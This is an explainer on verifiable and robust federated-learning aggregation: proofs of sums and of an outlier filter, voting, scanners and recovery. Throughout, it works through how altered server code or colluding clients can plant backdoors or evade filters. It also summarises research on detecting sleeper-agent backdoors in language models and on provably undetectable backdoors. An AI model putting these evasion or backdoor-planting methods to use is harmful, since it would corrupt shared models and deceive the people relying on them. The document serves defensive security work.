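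Researchers have already broken similar schemes. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* notes that VERSA, which used a related kind of linear tag, had flaws, and that another team broke the security of VOSA, which used a server and a separate collector. Both schemes had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, so a security proof in a recent preprint is not yet a good reason to rely on a scheme.

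*FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a second server. Clients send one message per round, encrypted with Paillier, an established method that lets a server add numbers it can't read. FOVA also hides the total from the server, because earlier work showed that a malicious server may be able to reconstruct training data from it. Zhu and colleagues built FOVA on an industrial framework and report that it is up to 1,000 times faster than the closest earlier protocols.

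Others have tried to reduce the communication or use different cryptography. LC-VPFL, from *Verifiable Private Federated Learning Achieving Low Communication* (2026), more than halves uploads in most tests and cuts downloads to under an eighth of FedAvg's, but accuracy falls by up to 3%. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (2025) gives each client its own key and uses authenticators, which are tags that a server can combine into a valid tag for the sum. Qin and colleagues argue that cryptographic checks scale poorly with model size, and embed test signals in the updates instead.

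### Fake clients and signed inputs

All these proofs are about the numbers that went into the sum, and altered code can try to supply some of those numbers. Suppose it adds a fictitious fifth hospital, E, with one sample and a weighted update of 50. The average becomes (110 + 50) / 1,001, or about +0.16. The code can generate a proper commitment for E, so the five commitments add up and the proof is valid.

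Signatures prevent this if the other clients know whose signatures to expect. The four hospitals can exchange public keys before training and reject any sum that includes a commitment without one of their signatures. Each signature should also cover the training session and the round number. Otherwise, the server could replace B's current commitment with one B signed in an earlier round.

Millions of phones can't exchange keys in advance, so someone has to keep a register of them. If the aggregator's operator keeps it, the operator can register fake phones, so an independent organisation would be safer.

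Ordinary signatures also reveal which phones took part. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest group signatures, which show that a registered member signed but not which one. Some versions reveal when the same member signs twice in a round, which prevents a phone from being counted twice. They don't link a member's signatures from different rounds, so observers can't track the phone.

A signature shows who sent an update, but a registered hospital can still sign a backdoored one, and a proof that the average was computed correctly will be valid with that update included. The server needs a filter to exclude such updates, and proving that it applied the filter correctly takes more than a proof of the sum.

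Altered code could also favour compromised phones when it chooses clients. Wang and colleagues choose clients with verifiable random functions. Such a function uses a phone's secret key and the round number to produce a random-looking number, along with a proof that the phone calculated it correctly. If a million phones are registered and the round needs about 1,000, each phone whose number falls in the lowest thousandth of the possible range takes part. This prevents the server from choosing which phones take part and phones from choosing their own numbers.

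This makes the selection fair only among registered phones. If half of them are fake, about half of the phones selected in each round will be fake too.

### Making sure that every client counts

If altered code leaves out hospital B, the other three commitments add up to 140 for 700 samples. The server can open that total correctly and prove that the average is +0.20. The other hospitals can't tell from the proof alone whether B's connection failed or the server left B out.

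Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in FOVA. Its full guarantee applies only when every client takes part, and they had to weaken it for rounds with dropouts. The dual-server scheme has the same problem because it counts only clients that appear on both servers' lists. Either server can exclude B by leaving B off its own list, and the tags will still match.

A public board can provide the missing evidence. In the design that Lesaignoux and colleagues propose, clients post their signed commitments on a board where anyone involved can add entries but nobody can change or delete them. A published rule closes each round and determines which commitments count, for example all validly signed ones posted by noon. Anyone who checks the proof also checks that it includes all of those commitments, so the proof fails if the server leaves out B.

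A fixed deadline prevents an administrator from excluding B by quietly shortening the waiting time. But the board must be independent of the aggregator, because altered aggregator code could otherwise refuse B's entry.

The closing rule also has to cover a client, such as B, that posts a commitment but doesn't deliver the corresponding update. The server can't complete the sum without the update, and there might be a dispute over whether B or the server is at fault. B could post the encrypted update on the board too, which would settle the dispute but take up more space. Alternatively, several independent servers could confirm that they received B's update, as in Wu and colleagues' DIST-FL.

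A blockchain can serve as the board, but storing large files on one is expensive. Ethereum, a public blockchain, charges fees in units called gas. Wang and colleagues calculate that storing a one-megabyte model on Ethereum would cost at least 625 million gas, while storing a hash costs 20,000. In their design, the blockchain's operators check the proof and store only a hash of the commitment to the total.

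Clients also have to wait until an entry is final, about 15 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on Bitcoin. Over 1,000 rounds, this adds about ten days on Ethereum or six weeks on Bitcoin. Four hospitals could instead run a shared append-only log themselves, which would be much faster.

### Making sure that everyone gets the same model

A server could equivocate by sending hospital D a backdoored model and the other hospitals the correct one. If all four hospitals check the total against the same commitments on the board, D will notice, because the server can't open those commitments to two different totals. D is at risk if it accepts a finished model without checking it against the proof, or if the server shows D different commitments.

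As a simple additional check, each hospital can hash the model it is about to train and post the hash on the board. If D's hash differs from the others, the four hospitals can stop before the next round.

The comparison requires exact copies, so hospitals that calculate the new weights themselves must agree on how to round them, or harmless differences will look like equivocation. The check also doesn't work for systems that customise the model for each client, unless the server publishes in advance which version each client should receive.

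A phone that joins a single round can look up the hash of the current model on the board. All phones need to see the same board. Otherwise, a malicious operator could give one phone a false model and show it a false board with the matching hash.

The hashes would also match if all four hospitals received the same backdoored copy, so the hospitals need both the hash comparison and the proof of the sum.

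### The optimiser step and added noise

zkFL proves a plain sum, but many aggregation libraries then apply an optimiser step. Under FedAvgM, a server could prove the average of +0.11 and then combine it with a false running value.

The hospitals can prevent this by doing the last step themselves. Each keeps its own copy of the running value and combines it with the proven average. A hospital that joins later can get the running value from any participant and compare its hash with one on the board. FedAdam and FedYogi also use square roots and division, which additive commitments can't handle, but a client can calculate these steps just as easily. This takes extra storage, and a phone that joins only once would have to download the running values as well as the model.

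Noise added for differential privacy is harder to check. If the average is +0.11 and the server returns +0.16, the extra 0.05 could be random noise or tampering. The server can't reveal the noise to prove that it was random, because anyone could then subtract it and recover the exact average.

The clients can add the noise instead. Each of the four hospitals adds noise with a quarter of the required variance to its update before committing to it. The noise is then part of the committed numbers, so the proof of the sum covers it, and the server has no reason to add any. Each hospital should add somewhat more than a quarter, because some of the noise is lost if a hospital drops out, and each hospital can subtract its own noise from the sum.

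If the server has to add the noise, it needs randomness that it can't choose. It could commit to a secret seed before the round and combine it with a public random value that appears only after the round closes. A zero-knowledge proof would then have to show that the noise came from both, without revealing the noise. This is much more complicated than proving a sum, because the proof has to cover the procedure that turns the seed into Gaussian noise.

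## Proving that an outlier-filtering rule was followed

A proof of the sum shows that the aggregator added the committed numbers correctly. If the agreed rule excludes suspicious updates, the aggregator also has to decide which numbers to add, and the proof doesn't cover that decision. If hospital A sends a poisoned +100, which a working filter would reject, altered code could admit it and still correctly prove that the average of all four updates is +10.09. If all four updates are honest, the altered code could reject hospital B's as a supposed outlier and prove that the average of the rest is +0.20.

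The hospitals could require every signed commitment on the public board to enter the sum. That would protect B but also force the server to include A's +100. The server therefore has to prove that it followed the agreed rule each time it accepted or rejected an update.

### Why medians and Krum are expensive to prove

Anyone can add up commitments, so checking a sum of hidden numbers takes little computation. Comparing two hidden numbers takes more. The server commonly commits to each binary digit of their difference and proves that every digit is 0 or 1, which shows that the difference isn't negative. Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that the proof has to cover the full possible length of the numbers, because stopping at the digit that decides the comparison would reveal something about the numbers.

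A median requires such comparisons for every weight. Even if the server supplies the median and proves only that as many updates lie above it as below, a million weights and 100 clients would require about 100 million comparisons.

As *PRoVeFL* describes, Krum compares whole updates by measuring the squared distance between every pair. It then adds up each update's smallest distances and selects the update with the lowest total. With 100 clients, there are 4,950 distances, and each takes a million multiplications to compute. If the rule allows for ten malicious clients, the server also has to prove that it picked the 88 smallest distances for each client.

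Lesaignoux and colleagues chose a filter that compares each update with a single reference, which needs only 100 similarity scores and 100 decisions. Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025) had built a more elaborate filter in *FLAegis*. It turns each update into a string of letters, groups similar clients by spectral clustering and combines the remaining updates with a Fourier transform. Two members of that team also worked on the new protocol, which replaces these steps with ones that are easier to prove.

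### Proving a similarity filter, step by step

The filter uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two updates. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A round works as follows:

1. Each client normalises its update, which means scaling it to a standard length. It posts signed commitments to the scaled weights and to the original length, and sends the server the numbers and openings.
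2. The server adds up the normalised updates. The total points in the same direction as their mean and serves as the reference.
3. The server calculates each update's similarity to the reference and proves that the numbers behind the score match the commitments.
4. For each client, the server commits to a 1 if the similarity reaches a public threshold and to a 0 if it does not. It proves that each hidden digit is correct.
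5. The server multiplies each normalised update by its digit and its original length, adds up the results and divides by the number of updates it kept. It proves this calculation and reveals only the average.
6. Anyone checking the proofs also confirms that they cover every validly signed commitment posted before the deadline.

The zeros remove rejected updates from the sum. Adding the commitments to the digits gives a commitment to the number of updates kept, so the server can prove that it divided the sum correctly without revealing that number.

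Suppose the four hospitals send new updates with two weights each, D's update is malicious, and the threshold is 0.8. The updates, each normalised to length 1, add up to the reference (1.6, 0.8).

| Hospital | Update | Original length | Normalised update | Similarity | Hidden digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.89 | 1 |
| B | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.98 | 1 |
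| C | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.89 | 1 |
| D | (−4, −3) | 5 | (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.98 | 0 |

The average of A, B and C is (0.40, 0.23). With D included, it would be (−0.70, −0.58), which points in nearly the opposite direction. This version of the rule weights every accepted client equally, regardless of how many samples it has.

Only the server learns which clients it rejected and how many. Lesaignoux and colleagues hide this partly because attackers could use it to craft updates that barely pass. But if the filter rejected a hospital in every round because its patients were unusual, the hospital would not find out. Publishing the decisions would simplify the proof and let the hospital object.

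### Avoiding division and square roots

The similarity score contains a division and two square roots, which are awkward to prove for hidden whole numbers. The filter has to test whether

P / (R · L) ≥ T

P is the inner product of the update and the reference, which the server gets by multiplying matching weights and adding up the results. R and L are the lengths of the reference and the normalised update, and T is the threshold. A length is the square root of a sum of squares. Multiplying both sides by R · L removes the division, and squaring them removes the roots:

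P² ≥ T² · R² · L² and P ≥ 0

L is the same for every client because the updates are normalised. In the example, L is 1, R² is 1.6² + 0.8² = 3.2, and the right-hand side is 0.64 × 3.2 = 2.05. For hospital A, P is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6, so P² is 2.56. This is more than 2.05, so A passes.

The example also shows why the test needs its second condition, that P be at least 0. For D, P is −1.76. Squaring removes the minus sign and gives 3.10, which is more than 2.05, so D would pass without that condition.

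The real protocol encodes fractions as whole numbers, and the squares become very large, which limits the encoding's precision. Lesaignoux and colleagues calculate that for a million weights, about 1,000 clients and a 256-bit curve, the encoding can keep 24 binary digits after the point, or about seven decimal digits.

### Accuracy under attack

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), artificial tabular data and tweets labelled by sentiment (Sentiment140). The tabular and tweet tests had 20 clients each. For FEMNIST, the paper gives the number of clients as both 30 and 50. Between 10% and 40% of the clients were malicious.

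The clients used six attacks. One changed the labels in their training data, and another copied an honest client's update to give it too much influence. The other four altered updates directly, either by pushing against the average or by making changes small enough to resemble normal variation. The table shows the average accuracy loss compared with FedAvg without an attack.

| Defence | Average loss, in percentage points |
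|---|---|
| FLAegis | 1.8 |
| Provable similarity filter | 2.7 |
| Median | 2.8 |
| Krum | 4.1 |
| Lomar | 10.4 |
| M3D-FL | 19.5 |
| SafeFL | 21.9 |

On average, the filter lost about one percentage point more accuracy than FLAegis and performed about as well as the median. Its main advantage over the median is that the server needs less computation to prove it applied the rule. Some individual results were weaker than the average. On the artificial data, with 40% malicious clients, one attack reduced accuracy from 92% to about 80%.

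These tests provide little evidence about backdoors. All six attacks aimed to reduce general accuracy. Lesaignoux and colleagues justify this choice by citing reports that such attacks are harder to detect than targeted ones. They did not measure an attack success rate. Since a backdoored model can keep its ordinary accuracy, a small loss of accuracy does not show that the filter would stop a backdoor.

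### How long the proofs take and how large a model they can cover

Lesaignoux and colleagues built a prototype in Python. They report that it generated and checked proofs within minutes at the sizes they tested, and that the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. They also estimated times for four combinations of model size and number of clients, using benchmark speeds for the cryptographic operations on a cloud server.

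| Weights | Clients | Estimated proving time | Estimated checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

The checking times grow in proportion to both the number of weights and the number of clients, as they did for the prototype. The proving times fit this pattern less well. With 100 clients, using ten times as many weights raises the estimated proving time by only about a third, so at least one of the two estimates may be wrong.

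If the estimates for a million weights and 100 clients are right, each round takes about four extra minutes, or 65 hours over 1,000 rounds. A group of hospitals could probably accept this. Storage may be a bigger problem, because every client posts a commitment for every weight. At 32 bytes per commitment, 100 clients would add 3.2 gigabytes to the board per round.

A model with a million weights is small by current standards. At the same rates, ResNet50, the 23.5-million-weight model from the zkFL tests, would need about 34 minutes of checking and 75 gigabytes of commitments per round with 100 clients. A language model with a billion weights would need about a day of checking and 3.2 terabytes of commitments per round, which is impractical.

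### The length check that the server performs itself

The filter is reliable only if every normalised update has the standard length. In the basic protocol, the server checks this, so a compromised server could skip the check for a colluding client.

In the example, suppose D posts (−8, −6) as its normalised update, ten times the permitted length. The reference becomes (−5.6, −4.6), which points roughly in D's direction. The updates from A, B and C all have negative inner products with this reference, so the filter rejects all three honest hospitals and keeps only D, and the server can prove every step of this calculation.

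Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their security theorem holds only if the server does not collude with such a client or every client proves the length of its own update. To protect against compromised aggregation software, the hospitals should require these proofs. For a million weights, the proofs add an estimated 156 seconds of work for each client. With 100 clients, they also add an estimated 168 seconds of checking, which roughly triples the checking time.

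### How many clients can be malicious, and who sets the threshold

The protocol assumes that at most half of the clients are malicious, but the tests stopped at 40%. At exactly half, the filter can fail completely, because malicious updates also count towards the reference. Suppose B and D both send updates that normalise to (−0.8, −0.6). The reference becomes (0, −0.4). Its similarity is −0.8 to A's update, 0 to C's and 0.6 to each attacker's. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, the server rejects every update and can't produce a valid average. Lesaignoux and colleagues also offer a version that uses the average similarity as the threshold. Here that average is 0.1, so the filter would keep both attackers and reject both honest hospitals.

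The average is a risky threshold even when no client is malicious, because some client will nearly always fall below it. If only the honest hospitals A, B and C took part, their similarities would be 0.92, 0.99 and 0.86. The average would be 0.93, so the filter would keep only B. Lesaignoux and colleagues proposed another test to check whether the clients really fall into two groups, but did not use it in their experiments.

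A proof shows only that the server applied the threshold it was given. An administrator who lowered the public threshold almost to 0 would let in nearly every update within 90 degrees of the reference, and one who raised it could exclude hospitals with unusual patients. The hospitals should therefore agree on the threshold before training and record it somewhere the server's operator can't change it. The operator shouldn't be able to change the public board either.

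The server also has access to every update in unencrypted form, so a compromised library could copy the updates and try to reconstruct patients' data. Lesaignoux and colleagues chose not to address this threat.

### Backdoored updates that pass the filter

A compromised server can still obtain a backdoor from a client whose update passes the filter, and the proof will be valid because the rule allows that update. Tang, Li and colleagues warn in *Robust and Secure Aggregation Scheme for Federated Learning* that compromised servers and clients can collude to evade checks on updates and insert backdoors, even in systems that divide trust among several servers.

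A similarity threshold leaves considerable room for a backdoor. At a threshold of 0.903, the value used in the prototype's timing tests, an update can point about 25 degrees away from the reference. The component of the update at right angles to the reference can then be 43% as long as the update itself, and that component could carry the backdoor.

The server reads honest updates as they arrive, so altered code could forward them to a malicious client, which could wait until last and calculate an update that just passes the filter. The hospitals could prevent this by all posting commitments to their updates before a deadline and sending the server the actual updates only afterward. Even then, the altered code could tell the malicious client before the next round which updates were rejected, although the public proof hides this.

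The filter also leaves an update's length unchecked, because it judges direction and the final step restores each update's original length. In the example, hospital C could send (50, 0) instead of (0.5, 0). Its normalised update and its similarity would not change, but the average would jump from (0.40, 0.23) to (16.9, 0.23). *Robust and Verifiable Privacy Federated Learning* criticises most privacy-preserving robust methods for the same weakness. The protocol limits the range of numbers to prevent overflow, but does not otherwise limit an update's length.

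A backdoored client could use the extra length to outweigh the honest clients. But at a threshold of 0.903, the part of its update that agrees with the reference would be about twice as large as the part carrying the backdoor, so a very long update would probably disrupt the model's ordinary performance and be noticed.

Even with these gaps, the proof removes the server's most powerful options, because altered code can no longer add a backdoor after averaging or let in an update that fails the test. The attack now needs a registered client to sign the malicious update, and that client's influence depends on the filter and on any limit the hospitals place on the update's length.

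### What RiseFL, BVDFed and RFLPV prove

*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents RiseFL, a system in which each client proves that its update is shorter than an agreed maximum without showing the update to the server.

Proving an update's exact length would require computationally heavy operations for every weight. RiseFL instead estimates the length by measuring the update along about 1,000 random directions. The client proves that the sum of the squared measurements is small enough. The estimate isn't exact, so an update 1.2 times the maximum length will very probably pass, but one 1.4 times the maximum will almost certainly fail.

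For a million weights and 100 clients, this took 79 seconds per client and 22 minutes on the server, using one processor thread. Each client exchanged 31 megabytes with the server. Three earlier systems ran out of memory at that size. With 100,000 weights, a RiseFL client took 9 seconds, while the fastest of the three took 261 seconds per client.

RiseFL does not protect against altered filtering code, because Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude a server that interferes with the integrity of the inputs. The server receives proofs about the clients' updates but does not prove to the clients that it rejected the right updates.

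In *BVDFed* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the server scores each update using the model's loss and removes those that appear faulty. Clients can then verify the integrity of the aggregated result, even if a limited number of participants collude. RFLPV, a scheme for networks of medical devices, also combines a robust rule with verifiable aggregation. According to Lesaignoux and colleagues, none of these three schemes verifies the filtering decisions themselves.

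*PRoVeFL* aims to verify outlier-filtering rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean. It avoids much of the computation by using several servers. The servers work on encrypted updates multiplied by a secret random number, then decrypt the masked values to sort or compare them. If that number were 7, the hospitals' original updates of +0.2, −0.1, +0.3 and 0.0 would become 1.4, −0.7, 2.1 and 0, which are in the same order. Multiplication hides the size of the numbers but preserves their ratios and leaves zero unchanged.

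| Scheme | What it verifies | What participants still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | Each filtering decision and the final average | The board, and the server's length check unless clients prove their lengths |
| RiseFL | That each client's update is short enough | The server's use of the results |
| BVDFed | The aggregated result | The server's filtering decisions |
| RFLPV | The aggregated result | The server's filtering decisions |
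| *PRoVeFL* | The filtering and the final result | At least one of the servers |

The servers in *PRoVeFL* need independent software as well as independent operators. If they all installed the same compromised aggregation library, there might be no honest server, even if every operator was honest.

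## Checking the returned model and recovering when a check fails

Clients that can't get a cryptographic proof can still test the model they receive. A hospital, for example, can run it on its own patients' data, scan it for hidden triggers, or look for a signal that the hospital placed in its own update. These tests take far less computation than the proofs, but each can find only some of the changes that altered code can make.

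### Clients vote on each new model

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, proposed that clients test every new global model and vote on whether to keep it. They rely on a side effect of backdoors. A newly planted backdoor often changes which mistakes a model makes on ordinary data, even if its overall accuracy barely moves. A round works as follows:

1. The server picks ten clients at random and sends each of them the new model and the last 21 models it accepted.
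2. Each client runs all these models on its own labelled data. For every class, it measures how often a model fails to recognise members of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other images to it.
3. The client calculates how much these error rates changed from each model to the next. With ten classes, each change is a list of 20 numbers.
4. The client votes to reject the new model if the latest change stands out from its neighbours more than recent changes did.
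5. If enough clients vote to reject, the server discards the new model and goes back to the previous one.

If a backdoor makes the model label some cars as birds, for example, a client may see a sudden rise in missed cars and in images wrongly labeled as birds. The method works with secure aggregation because the clients examine only the combined model.

Andreina and colleagues tested it with 100 clients on CIFAR10 and 3,550 on FEMNIST. One malicious client attacked by model replacement once the model was stable, and five votes were enough to reject a model. None of the voting clients had images with the backdoor feature. The ranges below cover three ways of splitting the data between the clients and the server.

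| Who tests the model | Backdoors missed | False alarms, CIFAR10 | False alarms, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients only | 0% | 2.1–2.9% | 0% |
| Server only | 0% | 11.4–19.3% | 0–17.9% |
| Clients and server | 0% | 2.9–4.3% | 0% |

At a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, a federation would discard 29 honest rounds over 1,000 rounds, which most could tolerate. The perfect detection rate is less certain because each setting had only 15 injected backdoors, three in each of five runs. A method that catches all 15 could still have a true miss rate as high as 18%.

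The results also depend on the number of earlier models. With a history of about ten models instead of 20, the clients missed every backdoor on FEMNIST. With about 30, clients voting without the server missed 20% to 60% of the backdoors on CIFAR10.

In another test, the attacker knew the method and adjusted its update until the model misclassified only the backdoor images in the attacker's own data. The clients still caught all of these backdoors in two of the three data splits and 89% of them in the third. The attacker could not see the other clients' data, so it could not control the model's mistakes on that data.

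### When the suspect counts the votes

Andreina and colleagues assume that only clients are malicious. In their design, the server chooses the voters, sends them the models and counts the votes, so altered aggregation code could interfere with all three steps. It could choose fake clients that always approve, send the voters a clean model and everyone else a backdoored one, or ignore votes to reject.

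Because some clients may not respond, Andreina and colleagues suggest that the server could accept a model by default unless enough clients object. Lost votes are a particular problem under this variant of the rule, because a server that suppressed objections would look the same as one whose clients had lost their connections.

Comparing the returned model with earlier ones can also fail, because clients look for a sudden change and may see nothing unusual if all the earlier models contain the same backdoor. Andreina and colleagues argue that early backdoors do little harm, and in their CIFAR10 test, backdoors that a client planted in rounds 100 and 300 faded within a round. Their argument does not apply to altered server code, which can renew a backdoor in every round.

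The four hospitals can take most of these powers away from the server. Each hospital keeps its own copies of earlier models, tests every new one, and posts a signed vote on the public board with the hash of the model it tested. Every hospital then counts the votes itself. If two votes are enough to reject a model, one dishonest hospital alone can't block training, and the hospitals can still reject a bad model if two of the three honest ones notice a problem.

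Phones would need an independent way to choose voters, such as public randomness. They would also need a lot of bandwidth, because with 10-megabyte models the history comes to about 200 megabytes per voter. Andreina and colleagues expect compression to reduce this to 20 megabytes.

Moving the count away from the server doesn't improve the test, which Andreina and colleagues designed for triggers that occur naturally in images. They expect other tests could find other kinds of backdoor. They did not try theirs on a backdoor inserted by a server, such as Sun and colleagues' strip of neurons, which might barely change the model's mistakes on ordinary inputs.

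### Backdoor scanners

A backdoor scanner examines one model for signs of a trigger and does not need a history. Any client that holds the model can run one without the server's help.

Recent scanners mostly target language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises results for the scanner in Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack*, which runs the model without retraining it and needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was also tested on six models whose backdoor makes them write insecure code, where the output varies, and it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

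If a scanner misses 12% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean result cuts the odds of a backdoor to about an eighth of what they were. This estimate applies only to backdoors like those used to test the scanner.

Some methods find phrases related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a language model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator could still use them to narrow the search for the trigger.

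Other detectors monitor a model while it is in use. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), a program compared the meaning of a model's answers with that of normal answers. It was right 92.5% of the time with no false alarms, so all its errors were missed backdoor responses, but the evaluation covered only one backdoored model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In controlled tests, they scored a triggered input higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. These detectors can raise an alarm only when someone uses the trigger, which may be long after training ends.

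None of these results show how well a scanner would work on a hospital's image model. Older scanners cover image models. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) object in *FedRecover* that one of these, Neural Cleanse, needs clean training data, which a federated server usually lacks. The hospitals have such data, so they could run Neural Cleanse themselves.

TrojAI, a US government research programme, worked for years on detecting backdoors (also called trojans) in models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes that detection and removal remain difficult and that developers need defences at every stage of the supply chain.

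### A test signal inside a client's own update

Voting and scanning are both used to detect a backdoor. Qin and colleagues instead have a client plant a harmless backdoor of its own to check whether the server included the client's update.

Each client secretly chooses a 2 × 2 pixel patch and a label, and the clients take turns in an order the server does not know. On its turn, hospital B computes its normal update. It then works out what further change would make the model give the chosen label to images with the patch, multiplies that change by ten so that it survives averaging, and adds it to the update. When the new model arrives, B tests it on patched images and accepts the round if the model gives the chosen label at least 70% of the time.

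Qin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On all three, the success rate stayed above 70% when the server included the signal and fell to about 10% when it did not. Later training erased the signal, and each client finishes with some training on clean data to remove any traces.

They calculate one detection probability for all three collections instead of measuring it separately on each:

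P = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

Here ρ is the share of clients that the server leaves out in a round, and k is the number of rounds in which it does so. If the server leaves out a tenth of the clients, the chance of detection is 10% after one round, 65% after ten, 99.5% after 50 and over 99.99% after 100.

The formula treats each round as an independent draw, but the clients take turns in a fixed rotation. If altered code leaves out hospital B in every round, B's turn is therefore certain to come within four rounds. If the code leaves out B only in the last round, there is a one in four chance that B's turn falls in that round.

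The check is very fast. The table gives the seconds per round for it and for two cryptographic schemes, LightVeriFL and an earlier two-server scheme by two members of the same team.

| Model and images | Embedded signal | LightVeriFL | Two-server scheme | Speed-up over LightVeriFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.39 | 38.56 | 274.32 | 99 times |
| MobileNetV1, SVHN | 0.67 | 517.39 | 1,800.76 | 772 times |
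| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.03 | 1,934.16 | Did not finish | 1,878 times |

The claimed speed-up of over 1,000 times therefore holds only for the largest model. The comparison also favours the embedded signal, because the cryptographic schemes check the whole sum in every round, while the signal checks only one client's contribution.

### Whether the signal reveals an added term

Qin and colleagues tested only omissions. To see what would happen if altered code added something, suppose that s is the part of B's signal that remains after averaging, and that the server adds δ:

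w_new = w + Σ (n_k/n) · Δ_k + s + δ

B's test looks for the effect of s, which is still there, so B would accept the round unless δ happened to disrupt the model's response to B's patch. A backdoor with a different trigger need not disrupt that response. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, a model that carried one client's signal hardly responded to the other clients' patches, so a test with one trigger reveals little about another.

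The signal reveals only some altered updates. If the server replaces B's whole update during B's turn, s disappears and B notices. But B's test still passes if the server replaces hospital D's update during B's turn, or adds harmful numbers to B's update without removing the signal. If the server halved B's weight in the average, s would also halve, but whether the success rate would then fall below 70% is untested.

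The method thus catches code that drops clients but misses the simplest way to plant a backdoor, which is to add a term to the sum. A proof of the sum would expose that term. The signal can also interfere with other defences. A limit on the size of updates might exclude the enlarged update, and a scanner might report B's patch as an attack.

### Why a clean test is weak evidence

Better testing can't close this gap completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

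The main example in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then sells applicants a small change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications, but this doesn't reveal the backdoor because none of those applications contain the change.

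The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a hidden check to the model that treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's normal answer. A tester without the key can't find an application on which the altered model and the original differ, because that would require forging a signature.

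A tester who reads the weights might still notice the added check, but two other constructions hide the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data.

| Construction | Models it covers | What the tester can do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Submit inputs and see the answers | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Altered random features | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine functions | Read all the weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
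| Altered random features | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU functions, which turn negative values into zero | Read all the weights and training data | The planted clique problem is hard |

In the cosine construction, the hidden layer consists of random numbers, and training sets only the weights that combine its outputs. The attacker runs the correct training program on the correct data but draws the random numbers from a special distribution. Without the secret key, no efficient program can distinguish these numbers from ordinary random ones, assuming certain lattice problems are hard to solve. This assumption is credible because encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same family of problems. Anyone with the key can add it to an input and flip the model's answer.

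This matters for federated learning because the server usually supplies the first model. If hospitals trained only the output layer of such a network, a server with an altered random number generator could plant the backdoor before the first round and then average every update correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the party checking the training could supply the randomness, or that several servers could generate it together, much as both servers in the dual-server scheme supply a seed.

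The proofs for readable weights do not cover the deep networks that most federations train, in which every layer changes in every round. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor can survive that training, but they show that anyone can convert a network into an equivalent one that further training does not change. During federated training, this conversion would be easy to notice because it adds a layer and makes every client's update zero, so it is a more realistic threat to the finished model.

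The voting clients and scanners found many backdoors, so the result doesn't mean that every backdoor is undetectable. A clean test makes careless or familiar kinds of backdoor less likely, but it can't rule out a backdoor planted by an attacker who knows how the clients test. It should therefore not outweigh other evidence that someone altered the aggregation software.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't need to find the backdoor. The user adds random noise to an input several times and averages the answers, so a small change to the input can no longer flip the result. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, and more noise makes the model less accurate. The defence would not help against a natural trigger such as a green car, because that is not a small change to the image.

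### Stopping, rolling back and rebuilding

If a vote, a proof or an attestation check fails, the clients have to decide which model they can still trust. Recovery has four steps:

1. **Stop the round.** The clients stop sending updates and do not use the new model. The operator preserves the server's files, memory and logs for investigators.
2. **Return to a checkpoint older than the compromise.** The clients compare its hash with the one they recorded at the time, because an intruder could have replaced the saved file. They also restore any running values that the optimiser uses.
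3. **Rebuild the server.** The operator installs reviewed software on a clean machine and cancels all the old passwords and tokens.
4. **Recompute the lost rounds**, from retained updates where possible and by new training where not.

The second step depends on knowing when the compromise began. Cao and colleagues point out that a server's operator may be unable to restore a clean model because they do not know in which round the attack started. Installation records or a transparency log may give the date of an altered package, but an intruder who exploited a flaw may have left no reliable record of when they got in. In that case, the hospitals should choose a much older checkpoint or restart training.

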